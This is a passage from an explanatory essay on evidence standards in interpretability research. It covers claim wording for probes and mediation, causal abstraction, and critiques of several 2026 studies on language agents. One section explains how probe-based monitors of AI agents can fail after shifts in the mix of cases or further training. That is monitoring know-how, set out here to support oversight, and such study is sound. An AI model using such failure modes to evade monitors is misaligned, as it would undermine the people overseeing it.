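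Their guide for classifying published claims puts "encodes" at the highest level, but their checklist for authors treats it as a claim of association. An author could follow the checklist and still count as overstating the evidence, so it is safer to say what the probe decoded.

In their scheme, a researcher could say that a component "mediates" behaviour after disabling it and seeing the behaviour change, even if the experiment involved no cue. If the forager's memory of injury affects retreat but doesn't respond to the shadow, it would pass this test even though it carries none of the shadow's effect. The table therefore allows "mediates" only with a named input.

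The estimate that about half of published claims use wording stronger than their methods support is rough, because language models did most of the classifying. Claude Opus 4.5, with human oversight, classified 53.5% of claims as overstated. When the same model repeated the work with a fixed prompt, the figure was 41.9%, and six other models produced figures from 34.4% to 65.6%. Agreement on the strength of each claim's wording also fell short of the threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance.

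### When prediction is enough

If an operator wants a warning before the forager retreats, a probe on the forager's unread copy of the shadow is enough, as long as the copy stays accurate. The warning is just as reliable even though the policy doesn't use that copy. Similarly, a probe can flag a language agent's likely failures even if the agent doesn't use the information being probed.

Joshi and colleagues do not object to such claims. One of their two examples of wording that matches the evidence is a 2026 paper by Kramár and colleagues about monitoring Google's Gemini models with probes. The paper makes claims about how well the probes perform, including where they fail to generalise, but not about how Gemini works.

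The operator needs causal evidence if they plan to prevent failures by editing the state. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's experiment, switching off a feature that predicted failure didn't prevent the failures.

Even if a probe is used only to warn of failure, its predictive link has to hold in the cases the operator will meet. Suppose a probe flags 80% of the runs that will fail and 10% of those that will succeed. If half of all runs fail, 89% of the flagged runs are real failures. If only 5% fail, that figure drops to 30%, even though the probe's ROC-AUC is the same.

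A change in the mix of cases can also remove the predictive link. In the earlier no-link example, the state predicted success only because it was correlated with difficulty. A monitor based on the state worked well for the original mix, but it would be useless if an operator began using the agent only on hard episodes.

Further training is a different risk. If the policy ignores the copy of the shadow, changes elsewhere in the network could distort the copy without affecting the forager's performance, so training for reward would not directly correct it. If the policy does read M, errors in M lead to worse decisions, and training tends to correct them.

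This is a reason to prefer a state that affects behaviour when building a monitor for an agent that will go through more training. The monitor could still fail, because training could teach the policy to use another number instead. The operator should retest the monitor on every new version of the agent, whatever causal evidence originally supported it.

### Does causal evidence generalise better?

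Joshi and colleagues argue for causal evidence partly in reply to Neel Nanda and colleagues, who argued in 2025 for a pragmatic approach in which researchers choose test tasks where success would bring them closer to a larger goal, then judge their methods by performance on those tasks. Joshi and colleagues respond that success on a test task supports a conclusion about the larger goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would lead to success on the task but failure at the goal.

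When some arenas are open and others sheltered, a number that records the type of arena might predict the forager's retreat as well as one that records the shadow. If every arena is open, only the number that records the shadow will still predict retreat. The operator could tell the two numbers apart before relying on either by adding a shadow without changing the arena.

However, their examples of findings that fail to generalise don't all favour causal evidence. They cite probes that fail when the data change, edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and steering vectors (directions that researchers add to activations to change behaviour) that go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. The edits and steering vectors are interventions, and they worked as intended where researchers tested them but not elsewhere.

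An intervention effect can therefore be as specific to the conditions tested as a correlation. Causal experiments help with generalisation when they test an effect under several conditions and show which ones it depends on. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that extensive robustness testing partly meets the same need, and that nobody has yet tested whether their framework predicts failures in advance.

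The most direct evidence for a monitor is its performance on the new cases. Causal evidence is more useful when the operator can't sample those cases beforehand, or when someone wants to change or explain the agent.

### Accurate predictions and unfaithful responses

Researchers sometimes train a model to predict an agent's or a person's choices, then experiment on the model to learn what drives those choices. In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, Xie (2026) tested whether a more accurate model is a better stand-in for the agent or person.

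Xie created artificial decision-makers with known rules. In one task, they chose repeatedly among four options whose average payoffs drifted over 200 trials. They learned from their rewards and tended to repeat or avoid their last choice. A weight between 0 and 1 set how much the rewards mattered. Xie then trained models to predict the choices: two neural networks trained from scratch (a recurrent network and a transformer), a fine-tuned Llama language model with 70 billion parameters, and a simple reinforcement-learning formula.

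To test the models' responses, Xie replaced the past rewards in each record with another decision-maker's rewards but left all the choices as they were. Both the predictive model and the true rule then gave new probabilities for the next choice. Let v(a) be the change in the model's probability for option a, and o(a) the change in the true rule's probability. The response error is

½ × Σ |v(a) − o(a)|

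summed over the options and averaged over trials. It is zero if the model's probabilities change exactly as the true rule's do.

The results below are for a weight of 1, where only rewards matter. Prediction loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, so lower is better. Giving every option equal probability results in a loss of 1.386.

| Model | Prediction loss with true rewards | Response error |
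|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0.356 | 0 |
| Llama | 0.392 | 0.539 |
| Recurrent network | 0.412 | 0.501 |
| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.592 |
| Simple reinforcement-learning formula | 0.556 | 0.407 |

The simple formula was the worst predictor, but its response to replacing the rewards was the closest to the true rule's. The replacement raised the true rule's loss by 2.067 and Llama's by only 0.194. Anyone who judged from Llama alone would have concluded that rewards hardly affected the decision-makers' choices, when those choices depended only on rewards.

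The neural networks' response errors are about as large as if the networks had ignored the replacement. At this weight, the true rule almost always assigns a probability of 0.925 to one option and 0.025 to each of the others. Its loss increased by 2.067, which implies that the replacement changed its most likely option in about 64% of trials. A model that ignored the replacement completely would therefore have a response error of about 0.57. Llama's error was only slightly lower than this, and the transformer's was slightly higher.

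The networks could predict well because past choices reveal a lot about past rewards. If a decision-maker keeps choosing the same option, that option has probably been giving high rewards. Llama's loss was still only 0.475 when Xie trained it without any rewards. Relying on past choices is a sensible way to predict, but a network that does so can learn to predict choices without learning how strongly they depend on rewards.

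More accurate models sometimes also respond more faithfully. In another task, where decision-makers searched a 5 by 5 grid for rewards, Llama had both a lower prediction loss than the simple formula (1.946 against 2.182) and a lower response error (0.368 against 0.487). Researchers therefore have to measure the response separately, which they can do only if they can run the same test on the process that generated the choices.

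Xie's experiments replaced inputs rather than hidden states, and kept the recorded choices fixed even though different rewards would have led to different choices. The Llama results also come from a single fine-tuning run for each condition. Probe results can be misread in the same way. If removing the energy readings from a probe's input barely lowers its score, the probe can predict almost as well without them, but the agent may still make substantial use of its energy level.

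### Locating a cause without explaining the computation

A common objection to mediation tests is that they show where an effect travels but not what the network computes there. Suppose patching shows that the shadow's effect on retreat passes through M. M would pass this test whether it records how soon the hawk will arrive or a decision to go home that the network has already made elsewhere.

The objection is correct, but it only rules out the strongest claim in the table. Knowing that the effect passes through M helps someone who wants to block that effect. To say that the network follows a particular algorithm, the researcher needs *causal abstraction*, a method that Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021. The researcher writes the algorithm down as a set of variables and rules, and states which part of the hidden state corresponds to each variable. Changing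 that part should then have the same effect as changing the variable in the algorithm.

For example, a researcher might propose that the forager estimates T, the number of steps until the hawk arrives, and D, the number of steps to the burrow, and goes home when T is no greater than D. The researcher also proposes that M records T. The rival hypothesis is that M records the decision itself. To separate them, the researcher copies M from one run into another:

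| Run that receives M | Run that supplies M | Prediction if M records T | Prediction if M records the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 5, T = 8 (stays) | D = 5, T = 4 (retreats) | Retreats | Retreats |
| D = 5, T = 8 (stays) | D = 1, T = 3 (stays) | Retreats, since 3 is less than 5 | Stays |
| D = 2, T = 6 (stays) | D = 5, T = 4 (retreats) | Stays, since 4 is more than 2 | Retreats |

The top row is an ordinary mediation test, with the forager in the same place in both runs, and it can't distinguish the hypotheses. The middle row can, because under the algorithm, combining two runs in which the forager stays should make it retreat.

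In general, let b be the run that receives the value and s the run that supplies it. The algorithm passes for that pair if

action of the network on b, with M set to M(s) = action of the algorithm on b, with T set to T(s)

The share of pairs that pass is called *interchange intervention accuracy*. It can be misleadingly high if most swaps shouldn't change anything. If the algorithm predicts "stay" in 90% of pairs, a forager that never moves will score 90%. Researchers should therefore report the accuracy separately for pairs where the algorithm predicts a change.

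They also have to test D in the same way, since showing that M behaves like T supports only half of the algorithm. They often don't know in advance which part of the hidden state corresponds to a variable, so they have to search for it. If the search is flexible enough, it can find a match by doing some of the computation itself, as a flexible probe can. Testing the match on new pairs and repeating the whole search on an untrained network would help detect this.

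Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the algorithm is the only correct description. A network could compare T with D by subtraction or by division, and swapping T and D would give the same results either way. So the claim should cover only the variables and kinds of run the researcher tested.

### State in the prompt

The word "state" can make evidence about a prompt sound like evidence about a model's internals. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* tests whether an agent's action follows the information that should decide it. In its main benchmark of 57,816 scored records, a model picks one of six actions, such as choosing an option, deferring or vetoing. The experiment changes the deciding information, which is text in the prompt.

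Removing the decisive text reduced the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-32B, from 99.8% to 3.7%. In a smaller experiment with two commercial models, the decisive text alone was enough for perfect accuracy, while the best prompt without it reached 20.8%.

But the decisive text in the smaller experiment contained the code for the correct action, so a model could succeed just by following it. The experiment shows that the models follow such text. One of them, gpt-5.4-mini, followed it in 95.8% of cases even when it came from a different event.

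Judged against the table, these experiments support the causal claim that changing the decisive text in the input changes the chosen action. They support none of the claims about hidden states, because they didn't examine what carries the text's effect inside the model. The paper states the same limit and includes a table of the claims it supports and the inferences it excludes, a practice worth copying in other papers. It also bases its main statistical inference on seven datasets rather than treating the 57,816 records as independent.

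Another part of the paper is purely predictive. Six models tried to find the file responsible for each of 300 real software issues. Adding a score for how well their actions followed the decisive information raised the ROC-AUC for predicting success from 0.873 to 0.935. The baseline already included the model, the code repository and the model's confidence, so the gain is evidence that the score helps predict success beyond those factors. Within individual repositories, the score improved prediction in 8 of 11. Comparing the six models on the same issue would be a stricter test, because it would remove differences in difficulty between issues.

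### A decoded map and an unchanged action

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They asked the model to find its way to a goal in a grid with walls. The prompt showed the entire grid at every step, and the model reasoned in writing before each move.

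They decoded three kinds of information from the activations:

- **A rough map.** On 11 by 11 grids, a two-layer probe identified the contents of squares with 75.7% accuracy, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. On average, its estimates of the agent's and the goal's positions were less than two squares off.
- **The distance to the goal.** Probes estimated this with an average error of about three steps.
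- **The coming moves.** After the model had reasoned, the best probe predicted the next move 66.5% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Before the reasoning, it predicted the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, where guessing would give 0.1%.

The prompt contains the grid, so some trace of it in the activations is unsurprising. The two-layer probe also did much better than the linear one, so it is unclear how much of the map the larger probe computed itself. Guessing is a weak baseline for predicting moves because routes often continue in the same direction for several steps.

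Arghal and colleagues checked whether the decoded maps could explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. They conclude that inaccurate internal maps account for a substantial share of the failures. But two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open grid, so many wrong moves would be right even on an unrelated map. Testing the same moves on maps decoded from other grids would provide the missing baseline for this effect. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid (87%) better than the decoded map (83%).

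Arghal and colleagues took pairs of grids that required different moves and patched activations from one into the other. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the positions where the probes had found the map. Patching all the layers at once did change it. In a control where both grids required the same move, the move stayed the same in all 144 cases.

The success of replacing activations in every layer provides little evidence about the map. Replacing them at the positions that hold the grid is close to replacing the grid in the prompt, and replacing them just before the answer changes almost everything the model uses to compute its move.

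Failed single-layer patches also don't rule out that the model uses the map. After a patch, the model may still recover the original information from other positions, including its own written reasoning. And by the time the model finishes reasoning, its move is almost certain, so a small effect would not change it.

The study therefore supports the claims that probes can decode a rough map and predict upcoming moves, but not the claim that the decoded map affects those moves. Arghal and colleagues leave that causal question open, so their statement that the model "encodes" a map is best read as meaning that their probe could decode one. To test for a causal effect, they could patch progressively larger blocks of layers before the reasoning starts, let the model write new reasoning, and see whether the model heads for the goal's position in the other grid.
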